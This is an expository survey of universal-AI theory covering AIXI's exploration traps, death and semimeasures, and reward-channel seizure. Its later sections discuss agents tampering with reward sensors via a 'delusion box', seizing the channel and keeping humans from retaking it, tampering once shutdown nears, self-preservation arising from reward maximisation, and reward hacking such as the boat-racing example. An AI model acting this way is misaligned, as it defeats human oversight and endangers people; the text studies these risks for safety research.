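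To see why the theorem holds, suppose a robot often finds itself at the edge of a roof. It has stepped off three times and survived, but will never do so again. There is a computable environment that matches the real one until the fourth step off the roof and then gives full reward forever. The robot would see the same percepts there, but each time it stood at the edge, the best attainable value would be 1, while its own value would stay below 1 by some fixed amount. Its shortfall would therefore not tend to zero, so the robot would not be strongly optimal in that environment.

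The same argument applies after any number of falls, so the robot must step off infinitely often. The argument can also be extended to plans of any length. If every fall has a one per cent chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 459 falls is about one per cent, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. A weakly optimal agent is also destroyed unless opportunities for destruction become so rare that they no longer make up a positive share of all steps.

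Cohen and colleagues leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem applies to every event describable in terms of histories. That includes the destruction of a bystander or a city, if the agent's percepts would show it.

The theorem assumes that there is "no heaven", meaning that the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1. It allows occasional full rewards. A supervisor could violate the assumption by giving the agent nearly full reward forever, and an agent designed to recognise this could stop exploring, but its behaviour would then be more or less fixed. But Cohen and colleagues state that the known agents, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, try everything even if a heaven is accessible.

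A more promising solution is to weaken the optimality requirement. The robot has to jump only because asymptotic optimality requires success in every environment in the class, including the absurd one where the fourth fall leads to paradise, however small its prior weight. The same requirement frees the idle robot from its baseless fear of moving. Because the requirement ignores the prior, it treats that fear and a well-founded fear of falling alike, as fears the agent has not tested.

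Most work on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming ergodic environments, where no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues object that algorithms designed under this assumption may fail catastrophically in the real world because they disregard that possibility. They regard AIXI's decision to stop exploring as reasonable. For example, one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he didn't try it, even though it bothered him that he might be missing out. They propose leaving exploration to a trusted mentor.

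The theorem gives no time for the agent's destruction, and asymptotic optimality gives none for its success. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* describes concrete convergence rates as likely impossible for such large classes of environments. An agent with a limited working life might therefore neither learn to act well nor come to harm, without contradicting the theorem.

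### Meeting the standard from inside a trap

The shortfall compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation, so it can be zero even for an agent that has ruined its prospects. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that destroys itself at the first step and receives no reward afterwards. No policy could do better from then on, so the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. The idle robot, by contrast, earns 0.05 when it could earn 0.9, so it fails even weak asymptotic optimality.

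Lattimore and Hutter noticed this in 2011 and thought it unavoidable when learning in environments with irreversible mistakes. In *AIXIjs* (2017), Aslanides recommends taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt". He adds that in an uncertain world with traps, an agent can meet this standard only by exploring so boldly that it eventually falls into them.

One could instead measure regret, the total reward an agent has lost compared with following the best policy from the beginning. An agent that destroys itself for no reason has very large regret. Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step tends to zero, but the proof assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. This assumption rules out permanent traps, which were the reason for measuring regret.

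The optimality results show that an agent can eventually overcome a bad prior, but they do not show that the agent is safe. A designer who wants both properties has to decide which hypotheses the agent may leave untested, and that again requires judging which hypotheses are plausible.

### Forced learning phases and curricula

People could make this judgement by controlling exploration themselves. During training, an operator would override the agent's choices and make it take many different actions, then let it act on its own beliefs. One forced step is enough to free a robot with the simplest dogmatic prior, and long, varied training would disprove many priors that predict hell for departing from a policy at some later step. The agent could explore while it was still too weak to do much damage and switch to cautious Bayesian behaviour before it became more capable than people.

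Training cannot test every harmful hypothesis. For example, a hypothesis might describe our world exactly, except that everything becomes wonderful once someone destroys the sun. No operator would run this experiment, and all other observations fit the hypothesis as well as they fit ordinary astronomy, so training leaves the odds between the two unchanged. A universal prior can give the hypothesis any weight below one, so an agent could finish its training with excellent forecasts and still try to destroy the sun.

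Choosing how much exploration to force is also hard. Suppose two physical theories fit all the evidence, and an experiment to decide between them would destroy the universe if one of them were true. The decision to run it must depend on how probable that theory is. But a minimum exploration rate that applied regardless of the prior would eventually require the agent to run the experiment.

A learning phase would be most useful for priors that are not good at first but become good after a known amount of safe exploration, though it is unclear how to define them. An agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced, while training would not remove the most dangerous hypotheses from a sufficiently bad prior. Even an agent with a good prior might need a learning phase in practice, because with limited computing power it cannot immediately work out everything its prior implies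 and will begin with a distorted version of it.

Teachers could also try to change an agent's beliefs through a curriculum, a planned sequence of observations. Nobody knows in general when a short curriculum can bring an agent's beliefs close to those of an agent with a different reference machine. Observation alone will not always be enough, since nothing the dogmatic robot sees while standing still can weaken its belief that moving leads to hell. Its curriculum would have to include forced movement, and ruling out the sun hypothesis would require destroying the sun. It is also unknown whether the priors of ordinary programming languages differ in ways that would require such dangerous lessons.

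## Death, missing probability and the reward scale

Cohen and colleagues did not define "destroyed" in their theorem about agents that must try everything. One possible definition is that the agent's experience ends. The probabilities in AIXI's model of the world may add up to less than one, and we can read the missing part as the chance of such an ending. Whether AIXI preserves itself then depends partly on how much reward that ending is worth.

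### Where the missing probability comes from

In *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*, Douglas Campbell gives an example of a machine whose output begins with 010 with probability 0.6, 0100 with probability 0.3 and 0101 with probability 0.1. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that the machine prints 010 and nothing more. Every universal reference machine has such a gap after every string, because its random input may start with a program that prints the string and halts. A universal mixture over environments has gaps for the same reason. The size of each gap depends on the reference machine.

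*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes semimeasures as primarily a formal necessity; their missing probability was not introduced to represent death. A mixture over only the computable probability measures would have no missing probability, but no program can list exactly those measures. A program can list a larger class that also includes the semimeasures defined by programs that may stop producing output.

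### Death as a state that pays nothing

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) treats an agent as dead when the environment returns no percept after its action. A policy chooses each action based on a history that ends in a percept, so an agent that receives none can never act again. The probability of death at a given step is one minus the total probability of all possible percepts.

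"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that missing probability is equivalent to the probability of entering a death state with reward 0. If an environment's percept probabilities sum to less than 1, we can add a new percept with reward 0 that has exactly the missing probability and repeats forever once it appears. This makes the environment an ordinary probability measure, and every policy keeps the same value because the new terms in the expected reward are all 0. AIXI therefore acts as if death led to a state that pays 0 forever, although its definition doesn't mention death. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state is worse than this.

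### Shifting the rewards

Suppose a robot is controlled by AIMU, the agent that knows its true environment, and has two actions. Working gives a reward of 0.3 at every step, and pressing an off button ends the interaction. Working forever has value 0.3 and pressing the button has value 0, so the robot works.

If we now subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards lie between −1 and 0, working is worth −0.7. Pressing the button is still worth 0, because there are no rewards to subtract from after the interaction ends, so the robot presses it immediately.

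In an environment without gaps, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the agent's choices, since every policy loses the same amount at every step. With gaps, an agent can avoid the loss by dying. Death always has value 0, so the agent prefers it when continuing has negative expected value. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't affect that preference, but subtracting a constant can. If we subtract 0.2 from each reward, the robot keeps working for 0.1 per step, but if we subtract more than 0.3, it presses the button.

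Martin and colleagues prove that both halves of the example hold for AIMU in general. If rewards are bounded and never negative, AIMU does not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If rewards are bounded and always negative, AIMU takes such an action whenever one is available. They assume that at least one action always has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent has no interesting decision to make.

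The first of these theorems covers only certain death. Suppose the robot can also take a gamble that ends the interaction with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives a reward of 1 forever. The gamble has an expected value of 0.5, so AIMU chooses it over the safe option, which has a value of 0.3.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. These rewards would make an agent seek death, so it would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself further. Its designers would not have to specify a forbidden act, which the agent might find a way around. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that it is hard to design a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself.

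### What AIXI learns from surviving

AIXI has to estimate the probability of death from experience, but it can observe only that it has survived a risk, never that it has died.

A robot can stay on its side of a bridge for a reward of 0.5 per step or keep crossing for 0.6. The bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing at each crossing, which would end the interaction before that step's reward arrives. With a discount factor of 0.99, crossing forever is worth about 0.30, compared with 0.5 for staying, so AIMU stays.

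A second robot does not know whether the bridge is risky or perfectly safe. If the two hypotheses have programs of equal length, crossing looks worth about 0.45 and this robot stays too. If the program for the safe bridge is two bits shorter, the odds in favour of safety are 4 to 1, crossing looks worth about 0.54, and the robot crosses. Each successful crossing makes it more confident that the bridge is safe, and after 100 of them the odds are about 11 to 1. It keeps crossing until it dies, on average at the 100th crossing.

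Martin and colleagues compare any risky environment with a safe version that assigns the missing probability to the percepts that could still occur. They prove that if the agent's class of environments contains both, the odds of the risky one relative to the safe one never rise, and they fall each time the agent survives a step that carried some risk. This holds for any positive prior weights, so no choice of reference machine prevents it.

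They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero in every computable environment, whether safe or risky. Their proof uses the standard weights 2^(−K), and changing the machine affects only the size of the bound. This limit matters little in practice for the robot on the bridge, because an agent that takes a 1 per cent risk of death at every step has no chance of living forever. On-policy convergence doesn't help the robot either, because it guarantees accuracy only in the long run, and the robot will be dead by then.

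AIXI's estimate of the chance of death falls only for the actions it takes. In another example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, and what it observes is equally likely whether or not the jump would kill it, so its odds that the jump is fatal never change. AIXI can therefore become sure that it will go on living without concluding that it is immortal. The cautious robot at the bridge likewise remains exactly as unsure about the bridge as its prior made it.

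### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They propose interpreting it as ignorance. When a program stops printing, it has only stopped making predictions, and the world may continue.

An informal account of this research, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, argues against interpreting missing probability as the agent's death, for two reasons. First, programs tend to stop after histories that have short descriptions. The agent's destruction may be one such stopping point, but many others are unrelated to it. Second, AIXI could expect its hardware to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to end. Its model places the agent outside the world, so it might predict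 a blank camera image and actions that no longer have any effect.

An agent that treats missing probability as ignorance has many probability distributions to consider, one for each way of filling the gaps. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability that here gives the policy's expected reward under the worst of these distributions. It is as if an adversary took the missing probability after each history and spread it over that history's possible continuations to make the policy's expected reward as low as possible.

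If the lowest reward is 0, the adversary always chooses continuations that give a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals AIXI's usual value whenever rewards are non-negative and include 0. So on the usual reward scale, nobody could tell from AIXI's behaviour which interpretation is correct.

The two readings give different results on the shifted scale. After the robot presses the off button, the adversary chooses continuations that give a reward of −1 forever. Pressing the button therefore has a value of −1 and working has a value of −0.7, so the robot keeps working. Adding a constant to all rewards shifts the worst continuation by the same amount, so it no longer changes what the agent does.

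The readings can also differ when all rewards are positive. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. Under the death reading, always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3, so the agent prefers action 1. Under the ignorance reading, even the worst continuation gives 1 per step, because no lower reward exists. Always choosing action 2 then has a value of 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

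One technical argument for the Choquet integral is that if utilities are non-negative and programs can approximate them from below, programs can also approximate the optimal value from below. The standard value under the death reading can lose this property when rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. An agent that assumed the best continuation would value the off button at 1 on the usual scale and press it.

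The definition of value can also matter. Hutter's 2005 definition for infinite lifetimes counts only the rewards in histories that never end. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) illustrates this with an agent choosing between a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and a tiny reward followed by an endless future with no further reward. Under the 2005 definition, the agent takes the tiny reward. The definition now in general use, which Martin and colleagues' results also rely on, counts rewards earned before the end, so the agent takes the reward of 1. Meulemans and colleagues note that the two definitions differ only for semimeasures.

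### Normalising the mixture

Solomonoff preferred to remove the gaps. His normalisation divides the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of those probabilities. In Campbell's example, 0 and 1 have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 after the string 010, so they become 3/4 and 1/4. This keeps their ratio the same but removes the possibility that the sequence stops.

Shifting the rewards has no effect on an agent with a normalised mixture, because the agent expects a reward at every step whatever it does. But the agent also ignores any warning that an action will end the interaction. Suppose hypotheses with 99 per cent of the weight predict no further percepts after the off button is pressed, and the remaining 1 per cent predict a reward of 0.9 forever. Pressing the button is worth 0.009 without normalisation and 0.9 with it, so the normalised robot gives up its work to press a button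 that will almost certainly switch it off. In the perilous environment, normalisation raises the value of action 2 to 2.

Normalisation does not harm prediction and can improve it. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that the normalised predictor does just as well as the original. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) proves that the normalised predictor eventually learns a computable pattern in some of the bits of a sequence even if the rest follow no computable rule, whereas the original can fail to. This fits the ignorance reading, on which the missing probability is unallocated and should go to the programs that still make predictions.

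Campbell opposes normalisation because some sequences end. He imagines a black box that stamps zeros and ones on a tape. Someone who doesn't know it will run forever should give some probability to its stopping, and the gap supplies this probability. Sterkenburg asks why not encode such an ending in the sequence itself. For an agent, this would mean a percept that marks death, with a reward the designers choose explicitly. The mixture would still have gaps, because programs that can print this percept can also stop without printing it.

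### What the reference machine decides

With rewards between 0 and 1, AIMU never presses the off button, but some versions of AIXI do. Under a suitable dogmatic prior, for example, AIXI works for nine steps and then presses the button because it expects hell if it does anything else.

The dogmatic prior also works with death in place of hell. Its main environment can stop after the first departure, since stopping is also worth 0. Normalisation would protect the agent from this version, because the environment that stops would no longer count after a departure. It would not help against the original version, because that environment keeps sending percepts with a reward of 0. Shifting the rewards to between −1 and 0 would make death attractive, while hell would remain the worst outcome.

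Even without a dogmatic prior, the choice of universal machine affects whether AIXI expects the off button to end its percepts or to leave it with blank ones. On the usual scale this makes no difference if blank percepts give a reward of 0. On the shifted scale they give −1 forever, the worst possible outcome, while an end to all percepts is worth 0, the best. If the two hypotheses have programs of equal length, pressing the button is worth −0.5, and the robot, which gets −0.7 by working, presses it. If the program for blank percepts is two bits shorter, pressing is worth −0.8, so the robot keeps working and the tripwire that Martin and colleagues suggest fails.

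| Claim | Reference machine | Reading of the gaps | Reward scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMU avoids certain, immediate death | Irrelevant, as AIMU has no prior | Holds for death; holds for worst-case ignorance if another action is worth more than the lowest reward | Under the death reading, needs non-negative rewards and an action worth more than 0 |
| AIXI avoids an action that would in fact end the interaction | Holds only for some machines | Can fail if one normalises the mixture | Under the death reading, can reverse if rewards are negative |
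| Surviving a risk shifts AIXI's belief towards the safe version of its environment | Holds for every machine, if the class contains both versions | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Adding a constant to all rewards can change what AIXI does | The size of the gaps affects whether it does | Holds for death, but not for worst-case ignorance or a normalised mixture | Depends on where 0 lies relative to the agent's prospects |

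## Whether AIXI would seize its reward channel under every prior

AIXI's prior and its reward scale both influence whether it presses an off button. Another worry is reward seizure, in which an agent takes control of its reward channel instead of doing what its designers wanted to encourage. For example, a cleaning robot could send its own sensor the signal for a spotless house and leave the floors dirty. The wiki article *Delusion Box* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with an early argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel rather than do what its users tried to train it to do.

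### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalized the worry in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). In their setup, every percept from the environment passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program that the box applies to the incoming percept. The box's initial program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that sets the reward to 1 and leaves the rest of the percept alone, so the agent still sees the world accurately.

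AIXI's framework already covers this case. If a program can simulate the world behind the box, another program can simulate the world and the box together, so AIXI's class of environments includes the combination. AIXI's definition refers only to the rewards it receives, so its calculation of value doesn't distinguish between earning a reward and faking one, although the difference matters to the people who set up the channel.

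Let P be the probability the agent gives to having a delusion box, and let r be the reward it expects per step in such a world if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P, because it brings full reward if the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), even if every world without a box pays full reward. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

P > 1/(2 − r)

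If r is 0.8, this is a probability of about 0.83. The agent will usually start much earlier, since the calculation assumes that in worlds without a box, the agent loses all its reward by trying to use one.

The inequality is the same for every reference machine, but P depends on the machine. Ring and Orseau assume in a footnote that the agent has already explored and now gives the box a high enough probability for their argument. A dogmatic prior can make this assumption false. If π is a policy that never reprograms the box and ε is 0.01, P stays below 0.01 even if the agent has read the box's manual, and the agent leaves the box alone as long as it expects more than 0.01 from π.

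Ring and Orseau argue that agents with other aims would use the box too. An agent that wants to predict its inputs would make the box show it a predictable sequence. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to learn as much as possible, would not keep using the box, because its own program's output would teach it nothing about the world outside.

In a second model, the environment can also change the agent's code. The code either stays intact or is replaced by a "simpleton" that makes the box show a reward of 0 forever. An agent with intact code can give itself a reward of 1 at every step, so it maximises reward exactly by keeping its code intact. If it knows its environment, it therefore behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive, even though nobody built that aim in. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way, but it would again have to find out about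 the box.

### Why an agent would test its reward channel

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that sufficiently advanced agents would find out how their reward reaches them. Cohen explains the assumptions in an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. The displayed number is always accurate, so the argument does not rely on a badly chosen measure of success.

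The agent can explain its past rewards with two models. In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera sees. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so past data can't distinguish the models. Holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera would distinguish them.

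The argument needs six premises, and the prior affects only some of them.

| Premise | Status for AIXI |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | Holds for every universal prior if programs can compute both models, since AIXI's class then contains them |
| The agent plans rationally and understands the value of information | Holds by definition, relative to AIXI's own beliefs |
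| The agent has no huge bias against the proximal model | Depends on the reference machine |
| Testing costs little compared with the possible gain | Depends on the environment, the discount and what the prior predicts for a test |
| Some available course of action would secure the reward channel | Depends on the environment |
| A far more capable agent beats people in a contest it can win | Depends on the environment and on whether AIXI has accurate beliefs about people |

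If all six assumptions hold, the agent puts the sheet of paper in front of the camera, finds that its reward follows the number the camera records, and discards the distal model. From then on it maximises that number. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain that this would endanger people because the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference, while people need some of that energy to grow food.

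Overwriting the memory cell that stores the reward would be a smaller and easier intervention. Cohen replies that people would notice and shut the agent down, so overwriting the cell is worthwhile only if the agent can also keep people away from it. How long it must keep them away depends on how heavily it discounts future reward. Suppose it earns 0.8 per step by working, or 1 per step after seizing the reward channel until someone stops it, and nothing after that. If the chance of being stopped is the same at every step and the discount factor is 0.9999, seizure is better only if the agent expects to keep control for more than 40,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is about 400 steps.

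Wyeth and Hutter repeat the conclusion of the 2022 argument, writing that AIXI's drive for reward would "arguably" lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose. The claim does not extend to every prior, because one of the argument's premises rules out a large bias against the proximal model.

### The premise about bias

Cohen and Hutter describe this premise informally as the absence of "strong innate convictions" about minor details of the world. Cohen accepts that some agents violate it. For a chess program, the model "I get reward when I win" is very short. The alternative model, in which a computer on Earth is simulating a chess game and reward comes when that computer registers a win, takes so much longer to describe that a rational agent would not spend any time on it. The program also has no obvious way to investigate the alternative by making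 chess moves.

An agent that does varied work in the real world, by contrast, already needs a detailed model of cameras, computers and people, so a hypothesis about its own camera adds few bits. The proximal model might even be shorter than the distal one. A program that simulates the world and prints what the agent sees must locate the camera anyway. The proximal model could then read the number from the image, whereas the distal model must also locate the box. This makes the premise plausible for a prior based on an ordinary programming language, but other universal priors can give the proximal model arbitrarily little weight.

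Designers could try to create the bias through training. They might hold false numbers in front of the camera and press a button to signal that the agent should ignore the reward at those moments. Cohen points out that a slightly longer proximal model still fits, in which reward is the number the camera records whenever nobody is pressing the button. Each such measure could add a few bits to the proximal model, and he would like to see research on whether enough of them could make an agent disregard that model altogether.

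### A worked example

The number of extra bits needed depends on what the agent stands to gain. Suppose a robot receives 0.8 per step for its work. Under its prior, the proximal model's program is ten bits longer than the distal model's, so the odds of the proximal model are 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.001. The robot can test the proximal model by tampering with its reward channel for one step. If the proximal model is true, the robot receives a reward of 1 at that step and every later one. If the distal model is true, it receives nothing for that step and then goes back to work.

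The expected gain is about 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.0002. With a discount factor of 0.99, one step counts for 1 per cent of total value, so a failed test loses 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. This loss is about 40 times the expected gain, so the robot does not test. With a factor of 0.9999, a failed test loses only 0.00008, so the robot tests immediately.

The robot with a discount factor of 0.99 would test if the proximal model were at most four bits longer than the distal model. The limit rises to seven bits at 0.999, eleven at 0.9999 and fourteen at 0.99999. As with the two slot machines, more patience offsets more bias, and a robot whose effective horizon grows without limit will eventually test, however strong the bias.

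If the prior also includes a hypothesis that tampering leads to hell, even a small probability of hell matters, because the robot would lose its entire value of 0.8 there. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the robot stops testing once that probability exceeds about 0.00014. The hell hypothesis can therefore prevent the test even if its program is twelve bits longer than the distal model's, which is two bits longer than the proximal model's. As the discount factor approaches 1, the threshold rises only to about 0.00024, a quarter of the probability of the proximal model.

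This hypothesis can be an ordinary one. If the operators switch off any robot they catch tampering, and being switched off ends its reward, then getting caught is worth as little to the robot as hell. The robot could learn about the operators by watching them, though, and might find a test they would not notice. Neither can correct a belief in hell that comes from a dogmatic prior.

These figures are illustrative, and the example makes strong assumptions. The robot, unlike AIXI, considers only the hypotheses described, and nothing it observes at work changes the odds. One step of tampering is enough to show whether tampering works. Successful tampering gives permanent control, and a failed test has no lasting consequences unless the hell hypothesis is true.

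Whether the robot tests also depends on how much reward it already receives. If it received 0.99 per step, seizing the channel could gain it only 0.01 more per step. At a discount factor of 0.9999, it would need odds better than about 1 to 100 to justify a test, so it would not test at odds of 1 to 1,024. A supervisor can therefore discourage testing, but only by giving high rewards for work that may not deserve them.

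### What the prior decides

Whether and when AIXI first tampers with its reward channel depends on the prior. Some universal priors prevent it from trying, as the dogmatic prior did with the delusion box. But a dogmatic prior whose policy π is to keep tampering with the reward sensor will make AIXI follow π even when ordinary work would yield far more reward. Under the indifference prior, seizing the channel and working look equally good to AIXI, so its choice depends on the tie-breaking rule.

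The robot can also get this evidence without running a test. If a bird lands in front of the camera and the reward changes while the number on the box stays the same, the distal model is wrong. The robot would then know that its reward follows the camera, however many bits of bias it started with. A dogmatic agent would also learn this, but it would still expect hell for tampering.

If AIXI correctly believes that seizing its reward channel would yield more reward than working, it will prefer to seize the channel whatever its prior. It always chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, and its definition gives no weight to what the designers intended. The belief has to cover the whole future, including the risk that people will take the channel back. AIXI can have an accurate model of how its reward reaches it and still prefer to work if it expects an attempt at seizure to fail.

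A prior can keep AIXI away from its reward channel forever, because AIXI never sees what would have happened if it had seized the channel. But if AIXI has seized the channel and keeps collecting full reward, its estimate of the value of continuing approaches 1 under every universal prior, by on-policy convergence. No other plan can be worth more than 1, so the most AIXI could expect to gain by giving up control shrinks to zero.

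Agents that explore regardless of their prior are more likely to discover that they can seize the reward channel. In the worked example, a Thompson sampling agent would sample the proximal model about once in every thousand draws, act on it and find that it works. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent would also eventually tamper, if it can still do so and is not already getting nearly full reward.

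### A dogmatic prior against tampering

If a bad prior can stop AIXI from seizing its reward channel, designers might want to choose one deliberately. The original dogmatic prior would be of little use because it ties the agent to one complete policy, and anyone who already had a safe and useful policy could run it directly. A narrower dogmatic prior would penalize only tampering. Its main environment would copy the ordinary mixture until the agent tampered, then give a reward of 0 forever. The earlier proof carries over, so an agent with ε = 0.01 would follow whichever plan seemed best among those without tampering, as long as that plan was worth more than 0.01.

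The designers would have to define tampering so that a program could recognise it from the history of actions and percepts. A rule against covering the camera would not stop the agent from editing the software that reads the image, or from persuading a technician to do it. The agent would have no reason to respect the rule's purpose, and it would expect no punishment for using a method that the definition left out. A very broad definition would also deter useful actions, since a robot that expected hell for touching the camera would never clean the lens.

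Accidents could also remove the safeguard. Suppose the robot bumps into the camera, the definition counts this as tampering, and the next reward arrives as usual. That reward rules out the hell environment, so the robot is then free to tamper. The designers could add environments where punishment starts only after more than one accident, or more than ten, but the agent could exceed those limits too.

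The dogma would also fail if the agent expected too little reward from obedience. For example, a robot might have a discount factor of 0.9999, earn 0.8 per step, and know that its operators will soon switch it off. Without the dogma, it would be certain that seizing its reward channel would prevent the shutdown and bring full reward. With ε = 0.01, seizure is worth about 0.0099 to it. The robot obeys until 124 steps remain before the shutdown, when the rest of its work is worth less than seizure, and then it tampers with the channel.

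A stronger dogma would solve this problem. With ε at one in a million, a single remaining step of work is worth about 80 times as much as seizure, so the robot would obey to the end as long as the operators kept rewarding it. But a stronger dogma would also make mistakes in the definition harder to correct, since the agent would avoid a harmless forbidden act even when it was badly needed. In Cohen's work on pessimistic agents, the agent instead avoids unfamiliar actions in general, so the designers need no list of forbidden ones.

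### When the agent cannot tell which rewards are genuine

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studied whether an agent could learn which rewards to trust in environments with finitely many states. The agent has to earn true reward, which reflects what the designers want, but it sees only an observed reward. A corruption function turns each state's true reward into the observed one and may do so differently in each state.

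An agent's observed reward can differ from its true reward because the agent seizes the channel, a sensor is faulty, or the scoring rule is poor. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent trained on a boat-racing game, which found that it could score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

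Suppose this robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 when it bakes cakes. In one possible world, the true rewards are 0 for the shower and 1 for baking. In another, they are 1 for the shower and 0 for baking. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends a share f of its time in the shower and the rest baking, then compared with the best policy for each world, it loses f per step in the first and 1 − f in the second, so it must lose at least one half per step in one of them.

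Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case loss is at least half the greatest loss any policy could suffer. The proof pairs each world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, with the corruption adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent's true rewards in the two worlds then average 1/2 per step, so it cannot do well in both.

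The theorem doesn't involve a prior, but it shows how much an agent would depend on one. A world and its mirror predict the same percepts, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. If the reference machine makes the mirror world's program three bits shorter, an agent that tries to infer the true reward will always consider the mirror world eight times as probable as the original. The dogmatic agent could correct its beliefs by exploring, but this agent could not, because no action reveals the true reward.

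Everitt and colleagues also study easier worlds, because allowing every kind of corruption may be unrealistic. These worlds have no traps, the agent can stay in any state, only a few states can be corrupt, and most states have a fairly high true reward. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward, as AIXI does, with a Bayesian agent that maximises its estimate of true reward. With 100 states that might be corrupt, both can lose 0.99 per step in the long run, which is close to the worst possible result.

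For the second agent, the proof relies on a typical prior making one state look best once the agent has seen all the observed rewards. In some world with the same observed rewards, this state has the lowest true reward, 0.01, and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. In that world, the agent settles in the wrong state and never finds out. The proof excludes only certain very even priors, which make up a negligible share of all priors. The prior therefore determines which state the agent chooses, but almost every prior allows some error of this kind.

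In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so a corrupt state can exaggerate its own reward without contradiction. Stories, human demonstrations and careful evaluations can remove this difficulty by giving the agent information about states it is not in. Suppose at most one state corrupts the agent's information, and three states each provide a report on the reward for standing in the shower. At least two reports must be correct, so the agent can follow the majority. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time if each state's reward is visible either from a state known to be safe or from more than twice as many states as can be corrupt.

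This result replaces a guess about the reward channel with a limit on corruption that the designers must justify. Without such a limit, the impossibility result applies again, because all the sources might be wrong in the same way. The proof also assumes that the agent can reach every state and come back, but AIXI's class of environments includes some with traps.

### Reward as a signal

In 2026, a critic of AIXI-based safety research raised the more basic objection that AIXI solves a different problem from the one useful AI systems solve. Developers use reward as a signal to bring about behaviour they want. In a computer game, maximising reward produces that behaviour, provided that the agent is too weak to cheat. In more complex settings, an agent can maximise the signal while ignoring its purpose. Such an agent is a poor solution to the developers' problem, even if it solves the mathematical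 one well.

On this view, the need to communicate with AI systems already shapes how developers build them. Developers first train a system on a large body of text, then apply reinforcement learning in short episodes with a fairly secure reward channel. Short episodes make it easier to judge whether the system deserved its reward, and the earlier training may make it easier to predict how the system will generalise. Developers would have reason to keep both features as long as they helped communicate what people want.

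The objection challenges the inference from AIXI to future systems. It doesn't affect the results about AIXI itself, which maximises received reward by definition under every prior. Some researchers who use AIXI as a model of advanced AI believe that agents that keep learning and plan far ahead will come to resemble it as they become more powerful, but they acknowledge that this claim needs a more rigorous argument.

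Cohen gives a partial reply in an interview on Hear This Idea. Some valuable tasks require an agent to discover its goal as it works, as when someone learns a new video game by watching the score. Such an agent has to treat certain observations as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with the physical equipment that delivers them, even if the observations are called a signal.

But an agent can use its percepts as evidence about its goal without making them the goal. People learn what others want even though they know that everything they see and hear comes through their senses. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining an agent's goals in terms of its model of the environment instead of its percepts. The agent then needs an accurate model, or it could mistake a dangerous object for a harmless one.

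The critic suggested that supporters could make the case for AIXI more convincing by describing a series of agents that begins with systems like today's and ends with one that, like AIXI, ignores the purpose of its reward. Each agent in the series would be better than the last at working out what people want.

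## Whether value learning escapes the dependence

An agent that tries to work out what people want needs a rule for turning its experience into a goal. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed such an agent, modelled on AIXI but without a reward signal. According to *Value learning*, he argued against simple reinforcement learning because an agent that maximises specific rewards can diverge from what people value. His agent instead has a pool of possible utility functions, each of which scores every complete history, and its experience determines how much weight each function gets.

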